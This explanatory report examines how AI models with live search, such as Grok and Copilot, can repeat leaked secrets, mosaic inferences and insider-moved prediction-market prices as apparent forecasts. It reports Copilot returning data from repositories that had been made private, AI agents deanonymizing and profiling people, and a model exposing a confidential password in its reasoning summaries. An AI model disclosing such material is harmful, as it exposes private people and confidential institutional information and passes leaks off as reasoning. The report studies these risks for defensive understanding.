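# Leaked Secrets in the Answers of AI Models with Live Search

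## Live search, leaks and forecasts

In an exercise that The Jerusalem Post published on 25 February 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok named 28 February as the day the United States would strike Iran, and the strikes began that day. When a model with live search is right about something secret, it may have reasoned its way to the answer or repeated information it found online.

Live search, or live retrieval, means that a model fetches current web pages, social media posts or data feeds while answering and uses them in its answer. Most of this material is ordinary news, but people also post things they promised to keep secret, companies publish files by accident, and traders with inside information move prices. A routine search can pick up any of this, and a forecast based on it can be mistaken for foresight. A correct answer may also be luck, which is how The Jerusalem Post itself interpreted Grok's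 date. Luck is easier to rule out than leaked information because it averages out over many questions, while leaks improve a forecaster's record for as long as they continue.

### Trained memory and live retrieval

A language model can draw a fact from its memory or from text that the software supplies when it answers. The memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge, forms during training, when the developer adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. A great deal of information about the world ends up compressed in those weights, but only up to a cutoff date, when the training data end. The supplied text consists of the user's question, any attached files, and search results.

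A model's training data are already months old when it is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and training data that end in June. xAI's *Release Notes* date Grok 4.7 to 21 September, and xAI puts the model's training cutoff in May. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 as the end of the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so neither model could have learned anything about February 2026 from training. xAI states that Grok has no knowledge of current events without its search tools.

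So a secret that got out this morning cannot be in the weights. Unless the user pastes it into the question, retrieval is the only way in. (A leak from two years ago is another matter, since it may well have been in the training data.)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the difference into two formulas. From memory alone, the model gives answer *a* to question *q* with probability P(a | q). With a collection of documents D to search, the probability becomes

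P(a | q, D) = Σ P(a | q, d) × P_ret(d | q, D)

where the sum runs over the documents d, and P_ret is the chance that the search returns d. Suppose a search has a 60% chance of turning up a leaked post about a secret deal. With the post to hand, the model names the deal nine times in ten; without it, one time in twenty. The model then names the deal with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Take the post off the web and the figure falls to 0.05, though the model is exactly the same.

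According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude starts a search when a request depends on recent or changing information, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. The software runs the search and places the results in the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. This cycle may repeat several times before Claude writes an answer with citations. The tool described in xAI's *X Search* lets Grok search X, formerly Twitter, by keyword or by meaning, look up users and fetch whole threads. Grok can also sort keyword results by newest first, so its answer can draw on a post from an hour ago.

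Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore the text they are given when it conflicts with what they learned in training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and on outside text when their internal confidence is low. An unannounced deal is far from a well-known fact, so models would probably rely on the retrieved text in that case.

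Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured leakage through retrieval separately from leakage through memory. They used 827 questions that were settled only after all three of their models had finished training, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The models had to forecast as of an earlier date. Without search, information from after that date carried at most 0.6% of the weight in the models' stated reasoning. With a search that was supposed to return only pages from before that date, it carried between 16.7% and 18.5%. The search let through later news rather than secrets, but a confidential document could get through the same way.

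### A merger that nobody has announced

In an invented example, the freight company Alderby has agreed to buy its rival Corvane. The boards signed on 3 March and plan to announce the deal on 20 March. Until then, perhaps sixty people know about it, including directors, bankers and lawyers.

In the second week of March, Alderby's company jet makes three trips to the town where Corvane has its head office. Anyone can see these trips on flight-tracking sites. They are an *indicator*, a lawfully observable fact that hints at a secret without stating it. Investors watch for indicators. In April 2019 a research firm noticed that a plane belonging to the oil company Occidental had visited Omaha, Warren Buffett's home town, and speculated that Buffett's firm Berkshire Hathaway might invest. Berkshire announced a $10 billion investment the next day, The National reported. Several hedge fund analysts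 told the same paper that tracking jets usually makes the next deal harder to predict. *Tracking Company Jets with ADS-B* describes a 2018 study in which researchers followed the aircraft of three dozen companies and identified seven cases of merger activity.

Now suppose a model retrieves the flight records, finds that Corvane has cancelled a meeting with investors and that Alderby has arranged a large loan, and estimates a 35% chance of a deal this month. This estimate is an *inference*, a conclusion reasoned from information that was properly public when the model answered.

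At ten past nine on 12 March, a junior banker on the deal posts on X, from an anonymous account, that Alderby will announce on the 20th. The post is a *leak* because the banker had a duty to keep this confidential. It would also have been a leak if Corvane's web team had put the draft press release on a public server by mistake. The banker deletes the post after half an hour.

By then someone on an investors' forum has written that Corvane is "in play". This is a *rumour*, an unconfirmed public claim whose origin is unknown. The writer may have seen the banker's post or watched the planes, or may own Corvane shares and want a higher price. Takeover rumours carry some information: in the sample of *Rumor Has It*, 33% of the rumoured targets received an official bid within a year. But a rumour that turns out true may still have started as a guess rather than a leak. *Clearly Heard on the Street*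 followed 42 companies that a newspaper column had named as possible targets. Eighteen received a bid within a year, but only two within 50 days, and the study concluded that probably not many of the rumours had begun as inside information about imminent deals.

Meanwhile, a trader who saw the banker's post has been buying Corvane shares. The price is up 12% by lunch, and a market newsletter reports the rise and mentions "deal speculation". The newsletter now contains a *laundered leak*, which is leaked information whose origin readers can't see in the text or number that carries it. Merger specialists look for surges in trading before a bid. Intralinks' *2020 M&A Leaks Report* (2020) treats a noticeable surge as a possible sign that somebody in the market knows about the bid, though it allows for exceptions.

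*Provenance* would expose the laundering. It is the record of where and when a claim first appeared and through which sources it reached the model. Here it would run from the banker's post at 9.10, through the trader's purchases and the newsletter at one o'clock, to the model's search at four.

Timestamps alone cannot show whether a model has repeated a leaked secret. Zhang and colleagues define τ(c) as the earliest moment at which a claim c is public knowledge or follows from public knowledge. This works well for their purpose, which is to catch forecasts that use information from after the forecast date. But for the date of the Corvane announcement, τ is 9.10 on 12 March, when the banker posted it. A model that repeats the date at four o'clock that day passes the test because the date was already public, even though the banker had a duty not to post it.

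The example is fairly realistic. Intralinks, working with Bayes Business School in London, found that 9.5% of mergers and acquisitions worldwide leaked in 2024, the highest share in 16 years of counting. The advisory firm H/Advisors found that the leaks it counted in 2025 came an average of 72 days before the deal was announced, which leaves plenty of time for someone to ask a chatbot about it. Both firms sell services to dealmakers, so they have some interest in leaks looking common.

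### Scoring a forecast

Asked whether the merger will be public by 31 March, a careful forecaster gives a probability. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score. Take the forecast probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose one model reasoned from the flights to 35%, another found the banker's post and said 95%, and Alderby announces on schedule:

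Reasoned from the flights: (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225  
Repeated the post: (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025

On this evidence, the second model is a much better forecaster than the first. But if the talks had collapsed on 19 March, the second model would have scored much worse, at 0.9025 against 0.1225. A model that repeats a leak scores well only if the leak is true and stays true.

Leaks on a small share of questions can help a forecaster with no judgement score as well as a prediction market. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. On the 144 questions that could be scored, the markets' opening prices scored 0.215. A forecaster who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If that forecaster gets a true leak on one question in seven, and gives the correct outcome 95% on those questions, the average drops to about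 0.215.

The leak need not be complete either. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) models leaked information as a pull on the forecast:

P = (1 − w) × P_hon + w × Y

Here P_hon is the forecast the model would have made honestly, Y is the outcome, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards Y. Subtracting Y from both sides shows that the error is multiplied by (1 − w), so the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². A vague forum rumour could be enough to give a w of 0.2, which would raise the honest 35% on the merger to 48% and improve the score by more than a third, from 0.4225 to 0.2704.

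The paper's formula was meant for backtests, which are tests on events already settled, but the same algebra applies to leaks found by live search. In both cases, the formula assumes that leaks move the forecast towards the truth, though some mislead. It also implies that leaked information helps most where a forecast made without it would have been badly wrong, as is the case with well-kept secrets.

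### From the secret to the forecast

The route from the boardroom to the chatbot's reply has five stages.

1. The secret: Alderby will announce on 20 March.
2. The public trace: the banker's post, the forum rumour, the share price, the newsletter.
3. The search result: a search service picks some of these out of everything else on the web and returns them to the model.
4. The answer: the model combines what came back with what it remembers and writes a few paragraphs.
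5. The apparent forecast: the user sees "85% by 31 March", with some reasons attached.

Information about a claim's origin can be lost at every stage. Anthropic's search tool returns each result with an address, a title and the date the site was last updated, and each citation includes up to 150 characters of the cited text. None of these fields shows who first made the claim or whether that person was free to make it. If the model cites the newsletter, the citation is accurate but omits the banker.

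A leak may also fail to reach the model. The banker may delete the post before any search service has stored it, or the model's search terms may miss it. Tao and colleagues sent their queries to four commercial search services under a common policy and got largely different pages back. Two people could therefore ask the same model the same question through different services, and only one of them would receive the leak. To show that a leak affected an answer, one has to show that the secret reached that answer and changed it, not only that it was online.

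### Two other problems called leaks

People also use the word "leak" when an AI service exposes confidential text, such as a user's prompts or a company's hidden instructions to its chatbot. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested models that were given a password and told never to reveal it. Google's Gemini-Flash-2.5 almost never revealed the password in its answers to users who lacked permission, but the password often appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. These secrets leak from the service itself, whereas a service with live search spreads secrets that have already leaked elsewhere.

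The word "leak" also covers cases where a model repeats its training data. It may reproduce a private document, or "forecast" an election whose result it has already memorised. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) audits this separately from leakage through search, and warns that the risk is higher for larger models because they memorise more. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking only about events whose outcome nobody yet knows, but that doesn't prevent leaks like the banker's post.

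### Who has a stake

A rumour that lifts Corvane's share price may force Alderby to pay more. H/Advisors also found that leaked deals drew four times as much negative commentary online as deals that did not leak. Larger deals leak more often, though, and would attract more commentary anyway.

The user needs to know what the 85% is based on. Someone who buys Corvane shares because of it may be unknowingly trading on inside information, or helping a stranger on a forum sell at a good price. The chatbot's provider benefits when the chatbot appears to predict events. Musk reacted publicly to the claim that Grok had predicted the strike, according to Republic World's *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran?* (2026). Evaluators want to know which model reasons best, but their rankings may partly reflect differences between search services. Tao and colleagues found that changing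 the search service could move a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models they tested.

Many people already use these answers to check what is true. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports 353 requests to Grok, and 312 replies, under a single AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. People did the same in the 2026 war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes some replies in which Grok missed manipulated material, and others in which it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, which gave readers a source they could check for themselves.

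## How secrets leave traces that a search can find

The UK government's plans for its Budget of 26 November 2025 got out early in three ways. On 13 November the Financial Times reported, based on an unauthorised disclosure, that ministers had dropped a proposal to raise income tax rates. On Budget day, journalists opened the official economic forecast almost an hour before the finance minister began to speak. Before the Budget, commentators had also estimated the forecast's contents from bond yields, inflation figures and other published data. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) acknowledges that such estimates can be reasonably accurate.

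A model with live search can find all of these traces, but a newspaper story, an exposed file and a bond yield differ in how soon a search can find them and in whether anyone can withdraw them.

### Leaks by insiders

An insider who wants a secret out can post it, as the banker in the merger example did, or take it to a journalist. Others trade or bet on it, and the trace they leave is a market price rather than text. A post is searchable on its own network almost at once. General web search is slower because a search service has to visit and store a page before returning it. Deleting the post removes it from the network's search but leaves the screenshots, quotations and reposts that other people have made.

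Leaks published in newspapers usually stay searchable permanently, because editors rarely withdraw a story they stand by. In August 2026 The Washington Post reported that senior US military leaders had warned Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, about the risks of prolonging the war with Iran. The paper cited unnamed people familiar with a classified document containing the warnings. NOTUS's *Pentagon Pushes Back on Report of Military Concerns About Iran* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who called the publication a crime and much of its content inaccurate. Parnell also acknowledged that commanders raise objections, calling them standard and saying that Hegseth saw them constantly.

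The protest also gave other outlets a reason to repeat the secret. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon furious over military recommendation leak regarding Iran war* names the document, gives its date as 14 August, and lists the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force among those who had issued warnings. A model could get all these details from this article about the Pentagon's anger without ever retrieving the Post's story.

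Even investigators with far more power than a search engine may fail to identify the person behind a leak. The Cabinet Office interviewed more than sixty officials, ministers and advisers about the Financial Times story and did not find the source. A model that reads the article can trace the claim only as far as the newspaper.

### Files exposed by mistake

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, normally publishes its forecast when the Chancellor, the finance minister, sits down after the Budget speech. On 26 November its web developer began uploading the document at about half past eleven to a draft area that everyone involved believed was private, but anyone with the document's address could open it. A website setting that let readers view documents in their browser bypassed the software meant to hold files back. The address was also easy to predict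 because it followed a clear pattern set by earlier forecasts, the BBC (2025) reported from the OBR's own inquiry.

Somebody was already trying it. According to the NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), an investigation by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the server logs contain 534 failed requests for the file from before it existed. The first came on the previous afternoon. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that an automated program made 520 of them, asking every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time. The rest happened quickly:

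| Time on 26 November | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.35 | First complete download |
| 11.41 | Reuters sends its first news alert on the contents |
| About 11.50 | Images and figures from the forecast spread widely online |
| 11.53 | Staff try to remove the file but struggle, because visitors have overloaded the site |
| 12.07 | The developer renames the file; a copy appears on the Internet Archive |
| 12.34 | The Chancellor begins to speak |
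| 13.38 | The speech ends and the OBR publishes officially |
| 16.16 | Last delivery of the file from a stored copy |

The stored copies were held by a content delivery service, a network of computers around the world that keeps duplicates of a site's pages, called a cache, so that the site can handle heavy traffic. OBR staff tried twice to clear the cache, but it delivered the complete file another 1,869 times after the original was gone. Only 128 of those deliveries came after one o'clock.

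The OBR's first inquiry counted 43 early downloads, but the NCSC, using logs from the cache, counted at least 24,701. HM Treasury points out that all but 13 of these came after the media had started to report the contents. From 11.41, nearly two hours before official publication, a chatbot could have found the main figures in news reports without opening the file itself. The NCSC attributes 984 of the downloads before the end of the speech to automated services, such as those that generate link previews or take copies for search engines and archives. The applications it names are social networks and messaging apps, not chatbots, but this doesn't rule out that a chatbot read the news reports.

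The same fault had exposed the previous forecast in March 2025, and nobody in charge noticed. The NCSC found 16 early downloads, and Reuters has said publicly that it read the document early. Reuters sent out its alerts while the Chancellor was still speaking, and HM Treasury found no evidence that either it or the OBR noticed them. An evaluator who checked a model's answers from that day would have had no reason to suspect a leak. By June 2026, the OBR was using GOV.UK, the government's central website, alongside its own, according to its *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026).

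Readers could open the Budget file early on the OBR's website for 32 minutes, and it was officially published soon after. A leak can do harm for much longer when the material is meant to stay secret. The security company Lasso had a repository, or collection of code, on GitHub that was public by mistake for a short time. Lasso made it private, and visitors to GitHub then got an error page, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had stored a copy. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that when the company's researchers asked two chatbots about the repository, ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that it existed but gave no contents, while Microsoft's Copilot returned data from it.

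Lasso then listed repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 but no longer were, and looked for them in Bing's cache. It recovered pages from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, Intel and Microsoft itself. The pages contained more than 300 passwords and access keys. Lasso did not ask Copilot for each repository, so nobody knows how many of them Copilot would have revealed.

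Microsoft classed the problem as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but within two weeks it removed the public links to cached pages. Copilot could still open the stored copies after people no longer could. In January 2025 Lasso used it to retrieve code from a repository that had been taken down from GitHub after Microsoft took legal action against a group accused of bypassing its AI safeguards. Lasso works on AI security, so it has an interest in publicizing such risks. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reported the findings and included an interview with one of Lasso's founders.

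This appears to be the only case anyone has documented in detail of an AI product giving out institutional material exposed by mistake, and it involves program code rather than a forecast. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes incidents in which AI search tools kept showing profiles of people, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone, but those incidents concern private individuals. Other cases have probably gone unnoticed, because a user who receives a leaked fact in an answer will seldom know that it was confidential.

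### Indicators

An indicator can appear without anyone making a mistake or breaking a promise. Aircraft show up on tracking sites while they are still in the air, and an embassy that sends its staff home usually has to tell its country's citizens. The question is how much indicators predict.

No one has shown that the most popular of these traces, the "Pentagon pizza index", predicts much. It is based on the assumption that officials working late on a military operation order food, so nearby restaurants get busy before a strike. The X account Pentagon Pizza Report tracks this using Google's data on how busy places are. Washingtonian reported that activity surged at nearly all the pizza shops close to the Pentagon at 6.59 p.m. on 12 June 2025, an hour before Israel struck Iran. Nine days later, activity surged again at one of them, and within hours the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear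 sites.

Marcel Plichta, a researcher at the University of St Andrews, told The Jerusalem Post that the data also spike around mealtimes and holidays, which is easy to mistake for a crisis. According to World Monitor, a dashboard that displays the index, nobody has shown that the index predicts military action, and the lists of crises it supposedly foretold are anecdotes.

The index could catch most surprise operations and still be wrong on most of the nights when it gives a warning. Suppose there are four such operations in a year, and the restaurants are unusually busy before three of them and on one ordinary night in ten. That makes about 36 false alarms, so only 3 of about 39 busy nights, or 8%, precede an operation.

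Flight data have a better record of giving secrets away. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, recounts a military audit which found that routine flight filings had let an adversary anticipate a third of bombing missions. The 2018 study of company aircraft mentioned earlier uncovered merger activity. But we can't tell from either finding how often someone watching the flights would have expected a mission or merger that never came.

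Nobody seems to have measured how often embassy departures are followed by war. They ought to be stronger evidence than pizza orders, since a government that withdraws its staff may know what is coming. But governments also withdraw staff as a precaution or to put pressure on an opponent, and people remember the departures that came before a war. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College publication, notes that even professional warning intelligence is not designed to predict specific events. Indicators like these can justify raising the probability of a strike over the coming weeks but hardly justify naming the day, so a model that names one has either guessed or used other information.

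People cannot delete an indicator as they would a post, but they can change the behaviour that produces it. After the audit, the armed forces in Al Ameen's example changed their procedures, and the share of missions the adversary could anticipate fell to one in twenty. Hegseth has joked about ordering lots of pizza on random nights to confuse the trackers. Such changes can also be revealing. Al Ameen cites a retailer whose order numbers ran in sequence, which let investors estimate its sales. The company began to skip numbers, and investors detected the skipping.

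### The mosaic effect

In the merger example, a model arrived at a 35% chance of a deal this month from three public facts: Alderby's flights to Corvane's home town, Corvane's cancelled meeting with investors, and Alderby's large loan. None of the three is worth much alone. Say that the chance of a deal in any given month is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Say also that such flights are six times as likely when a deal is coming as when it isn't, and that the cancelled meeting and the loan are each three times as likely. If the three facts are otherwise unrelated, the ratios multiply:

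(1/99) × 6 × 3 × 3 = 54/99

Odds of 54 to 99 equal a probability of 35%. The flights alone would have given less than 6%, and the loan alone about 3%. If Corvane also advertises for someone to combine its depots with those of another freight company, and such an advertisement is twenty times as likely when a deal is coming, the probability rises to 92%, even though nobody has leaked the secret.

This is the *mosaic effect*, the disclosure of a secret by combining individually harmless facts. Companies and governments used to be protected because few people had the time to collect all the pieces. Language models with search can collect them with little effort. Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts from a person's name and employer, searches, reads, and uses the results to choose its next search. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Running on GPT-4o,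 a model from 2024, it found about 70 facts per person in a little over five minutes, and 92% were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes to find 15 facts, all of them correct. Without search, GPT-4o offered about four facts per person, none of them correct, so the agent's information clearly came from the web and not from the model's memory.

Many of those facts were openly published on a web page. But Chen and colleagues also count conclusions that appear in no single source, such as the identity of an anonymous poster. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs (2026)* tested this directly by having an agent try to identify scientists from anonymised interviews. The agent named 9 of 33 correctly and 2 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. On two sets of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52% of the people, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were right. The study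 could not separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

Companies seem to be harder. Al Ameen invented sixteen firms, generated 18 months of public records for each, and asked four language models 128 questions about the firms' private affairs. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 were the larger two. The score of any such reader has three ingredients:

Acc = L × RA + G

Acc is the share of questions that the reader answers correctly. L is the share whose answers the public record supports, RA is the share of those that the reader gets right, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck. If the record supports 20% of the answers, and the reader gets 70% of those right and correctly guesses the answers to another 12% of all questions, then Acc is 26%, and nearly half of that comes from luck.

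Luck played the largest part in the results. Always giving the most common answer was right in 479 of 1,842 cases, while the best of the four models was right in 212, partly because Al Ameen had told the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Most of the lucky answers were "no". Most firms, for example, have no acquisition pending, and no firm publishes a notice saying so. For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the four models and neither version of Al Ameen's own program gave a correct answer for any firm. None of them gave any answer, right or wrong, when asked to name an acquisition target or say when a deal would be signed.

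Better models might do more with the same records, and invented firms may leave fewer clues than real ones. When Al Ameen's program examined public technical records about internet domains, it identified 13 suppliers to Apple and 23 to the software company Palantir, none of them named in the company text it had collected. Still, the models improved far more when Al Ameen added articles that stated 363 of the private facts in ordinary prose. Each model then gained about 200 to 250 correct answers. This suggests that a model that names a secret deal and its date is more likely to have read them somewhere than to have pieced them together from fragments.

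In 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified weapons-testing reports from public access because adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of weaknesses, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026). The Pentagon cannot remove copies that people had already downloaded. *MosaicLeaks (2026)* studies a similar risk in research agents that search the web while working with a company's private documents. Taken together, their queries can reveal what is in the documents to anyone who sees the queries.

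A mosaic, a secret pieced together from several facts, is harder to withdraw than a file because more than one combination of facts may reveal it. If revealing the secret takes the flights plus either the loan or the cancelled meeting, hiding the flights protects it. If the loan and the meeting together would also reveal it, Alderby and Corvane have to hide two of the three facts. In Al Ameen's tests, replacing a revealing sentence with a vaguer true one hid every secret from all four models, but each secret rested on a single sentence. Nobody knows yet how well this replacement works when a secret can be pieced together in several ways.

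For judging a forecast, the 35% on the merger still counts as an inference and not a leak. That distinction is less comforting to Alderby, because a rival who learns of the deal from a good enough mosaic can do as much damage as one who read the banker's post. With a mosaic, though, Alderby has no leaker to discipline or post to remove.

Some of the evidence a model combines may itself come from a leak. Suppose the model had never seen the loan but had noticed the 12% rise in Corvane's share price, and that such a rise is also three times as likely when a deal is coming. The calculation would again give 35%. But the price rose because a trader had read the banker's post. Without the price rise, the estimate would have been 15%, so more than half of the 35% comes from a leak, even though the model cited only flight records, a cancelled meeting and a share price.

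## Prediction-market prices as carriers of inside knowledge

Corvane's share price was only weak evidence of the banker's secret, since share prices also respond to profits, interest rates and other things. A prediction-market contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens, so readers treat its price as the probability of that event, and an insider's bet moves that price.

An account called Magamyman first bought the contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February 2026 when it stood at about 17 cents on Polymarket, a large prediction market. News of the strike broke 71 minutes later, and the account made about $553,000. According to the law professors Mitts and Ofir in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, it was one of six new accounts that together made about $1.2 million by buying this contract in the hours before the attack. The Jerusalem Post had already published Grok's answer on 25 February,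 so these bets cannot have influenced it. But a chatbot that looked up the contract during those 71 minutes would have found a price that the six accounts had probably helped to set.

### From a bet to a bare number

Suppose Polymarket lists a contract on whether Alderby will announce its takeover of Corvane by 31 March, and the last trade was at 20 cents. Sellers are offering 10,000 contracts at 20 cents, 10,000 at 25 cents and 10,000 at 32 cents. The trader who saw the banker's post buys all of them for $7,700. If Alderby announces the takeover by the deadline, the contracts will pay $30,000. The latest price is now 32 cents, so a single buyer has raised the apparent chance of a deal by 12 percentage points.

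An insider whose secret is about to come out has no time to spread out purchases, as a patient trader would, to keep the price down. For this reason, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts a sudden jump in price as one possible sign of insider trading.

Other traders then stop selling cheaply, because they cannot rule out that a big buyer knows something. On Polymarket they can also see which account made each trade, though not the owner's name, because every trade is recorded on a public blockchain. A new account that puts thousands of dollars on one unlikely event stands out. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, some trading bots look for this pattern and alert their users so that the users can make the same bet. Suppose these users, who have not seen the banker's post, push the price from 32 to 45 cents by copying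 someone who has.

A newsletter then reports that traders give the Alderby deal a 45% chance, a model retrieves the newsletter, and the user reads that a deal this month is quite possible. The answer passes on the leak without revealing its origin, because the model received the price but not the record of suspicious purchases, which is still on the blockchain. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) argue in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* that quoting odds is closer to quoting a source than to citing a measurement, since the number depends on who chose to trade.

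### Prices inside chatbots and search engines

X named Polymarket its official prediction-market partner on 6 June 2025. Less than three weeks earlier, Polymarket's rival Kalshi had announced a deal with X and then retracted it (O'Boyle, 2025, *Musk's X Teams Up With Polymarket After Apparent Kalshi Snub*). X and Polymarket did not publish the full terms of their deal. SBC News (2025) describes a planned product that would give Polymarket data and relevant posts from X, and notes written by Grok. This could create a loop in which Grok explains a price movement to traders, they trade on the explanation, and Grok later retrieves the new price as evidence.

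Kalshi announced its own partnership with xAI in July 2025. In November 2025 Google said it would add odds from both exchanges to Search and Google Finance. In July 2026 ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds for World Cup matches. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, calls this OpenAI's first deal with a prediction market. ChatGPT named Kalshi as the source of the odds but did not disclose whether Kalshi had paid for the placement, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Kalshi Odds in ChatGPT is the Peanut Butter and Chocolate of Things*.

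By October 2026, such links extended beyond sport. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) found that all the leading providers' chatbots gave users direct links to prediction markets on the Texas Senate race, although betting on elections is a crime in the state.

A model can find prediction-market prices without a partnership. Dow Jones has agreed to carry Polymarket's odds in its publications, including The Wall Street Journal, and CNN and CNBC have similar arrangements with other exchanges. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Polymarket also gives official badges to outside accounts on X, including one that had posted updates on the war in Ukraine. Grok can find posts from such accounts in an ordinary search of X. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much weight a model gives to a price when it writes a forecast.

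### Signs of inside betting

Mitts and Ofir examined more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of one wallet, meaning an account on the blockchain, and one market, since an insider may have secret knowledge of one event and none of any other. Five signals raise the score:

- the bet is large compared with other people's bets;
- it is large compared with the same trader's other bets;
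- it made a profit;
- it came shortly before the event;
- the trader bet heavily in one direction.

The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. These won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance. Mitts and Ofir estimate the abnormal profit at about $143 million. They consider that figure almost certainly too low, because the screen covers only purchases, excludes positions under $500 and misses insiders who deliberately keep their bets small.

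The win rate is less striking because profit is one of the five signals, so the flagged bets were likely to include a large share of winners. The $143 million also averages only about $680 per pair, which suggests a few very large cases and many small ones. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that a winning bet may have been a hedge against another position, and that without direct evidence of what a trader knew, they may be looking at unlikely coincidences. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts said that there is a problem but that its scope is "open for debate". The suspicion no longer rests on statistics alone, because prosecutors have since charged a US soldier over bets on the operation against Venezuela's president.

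The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, used a simpler test on every market that Polymarket had settled by mid-March 2026. It counted "longshot" bets, in which one wallet spends at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are about right, at most 35% of these bets should win. Across all markets 14% won, but in markets on military action and defence 52% did. In those markets, winning longshots also outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before the markets closed.

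That 52% is suggestive, but the bets behind it are not independent. Polymarket had separate contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran by 21, 22 and 23 June 2025. Traders placed 19 longshot bets on these contracts, and all 19 won when the strike came on 21 June. Eight wallets shared $1.8 million in profit. Four of the eight had almost perfect records across these markets and sold almost nothing before the contracts paid out, although most winners took some profit early. These four seem to have been sure of the outcome, though a stubborn gambler who got lucky would leave the same record.

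The Collective's figures show how common such luck is. In markets decided by the general public, such as elections, few people can have inside knowledge, yet 11% of the wallets that bet on longshots won at least 90% of those bets. Someone who bets once and wins has a perfect record. In markets decided by armies, governments and other institutions, where insiders are most likely, the share was 18%, so luck could account for more than half of the near-perfect records even there.

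The group's second study, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026), sorts 12,355 longshot bettors into four types. The 556 "Orcas", the suspected insiders, bet on only one or two kinds of market and win at least 75% of their longshots. The 3,278 "whales" trade in large volumes, the 760 "bots" are at least partly automated, and the rest are "small fish". Of the Orcas, 152 were active in military markets and together won more than $8 million there. More than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account, which is hard to explain by luck.

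According to the announcement of that study, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, whales and bots piled into positions that Orcas had taken first, before the strikes on Iran in both June 2025 and February 2026. This is the best evidence so far that traders copy suspected insiders. If they do, a small inside bet can move a price much further than the insider's money alone would. But the order of the bets does not prove copying, because both groups may have been reacting to the same news or rumours. The average whale also lost 2%, so if whales do copy insiders, this has not been enough to make them profitable on average.

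A third group of researchers, led by Roberto Gomez-Cram, flagged 1,950 Polymarket accounts that opened shortly before one event and went quiet after it. Crypto.news reports that these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but were active in too few events to explain the markets' overall accuracy. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, points out that nobody has checked how many of the 1,950 were insiders. If most were, a model that retrieves a Polymarket price will usually get one that reflects no inside knowledge, and occasionally one that depends heavily on it.

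### What prices gave away in advance

If insiders regularly moved prices well before secret events, the prices should work as warnings. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Whether Is Not When*, using 1.24 billion Polymarket trades up to September 2026.

Polymarket has reported that its prices are right 90.4% of the time a month ahead, counting a price as right if it is on the correct side of 50 cents. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets end in "no", so always answering "no" would be right that often. Fan and colleagues therefore looked only at events that happened, and checked how often the price had been at 50 cents or more beforehand. They found 208 unscheduled geopolitical events and dated each one by the first qualifying report on the web.

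One day before the first report, 193 of these events had a contract trading, and the price was at least 50 cents for 109 of them (56%). This included all 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, whose dates are known in advance. Talks and meetings between governments had a median price of 97 cents a day ahead, while military strikes and ceasefires had a median of 32 cents. Prices were thus a poor guide to the events that governments try hardest to hide.

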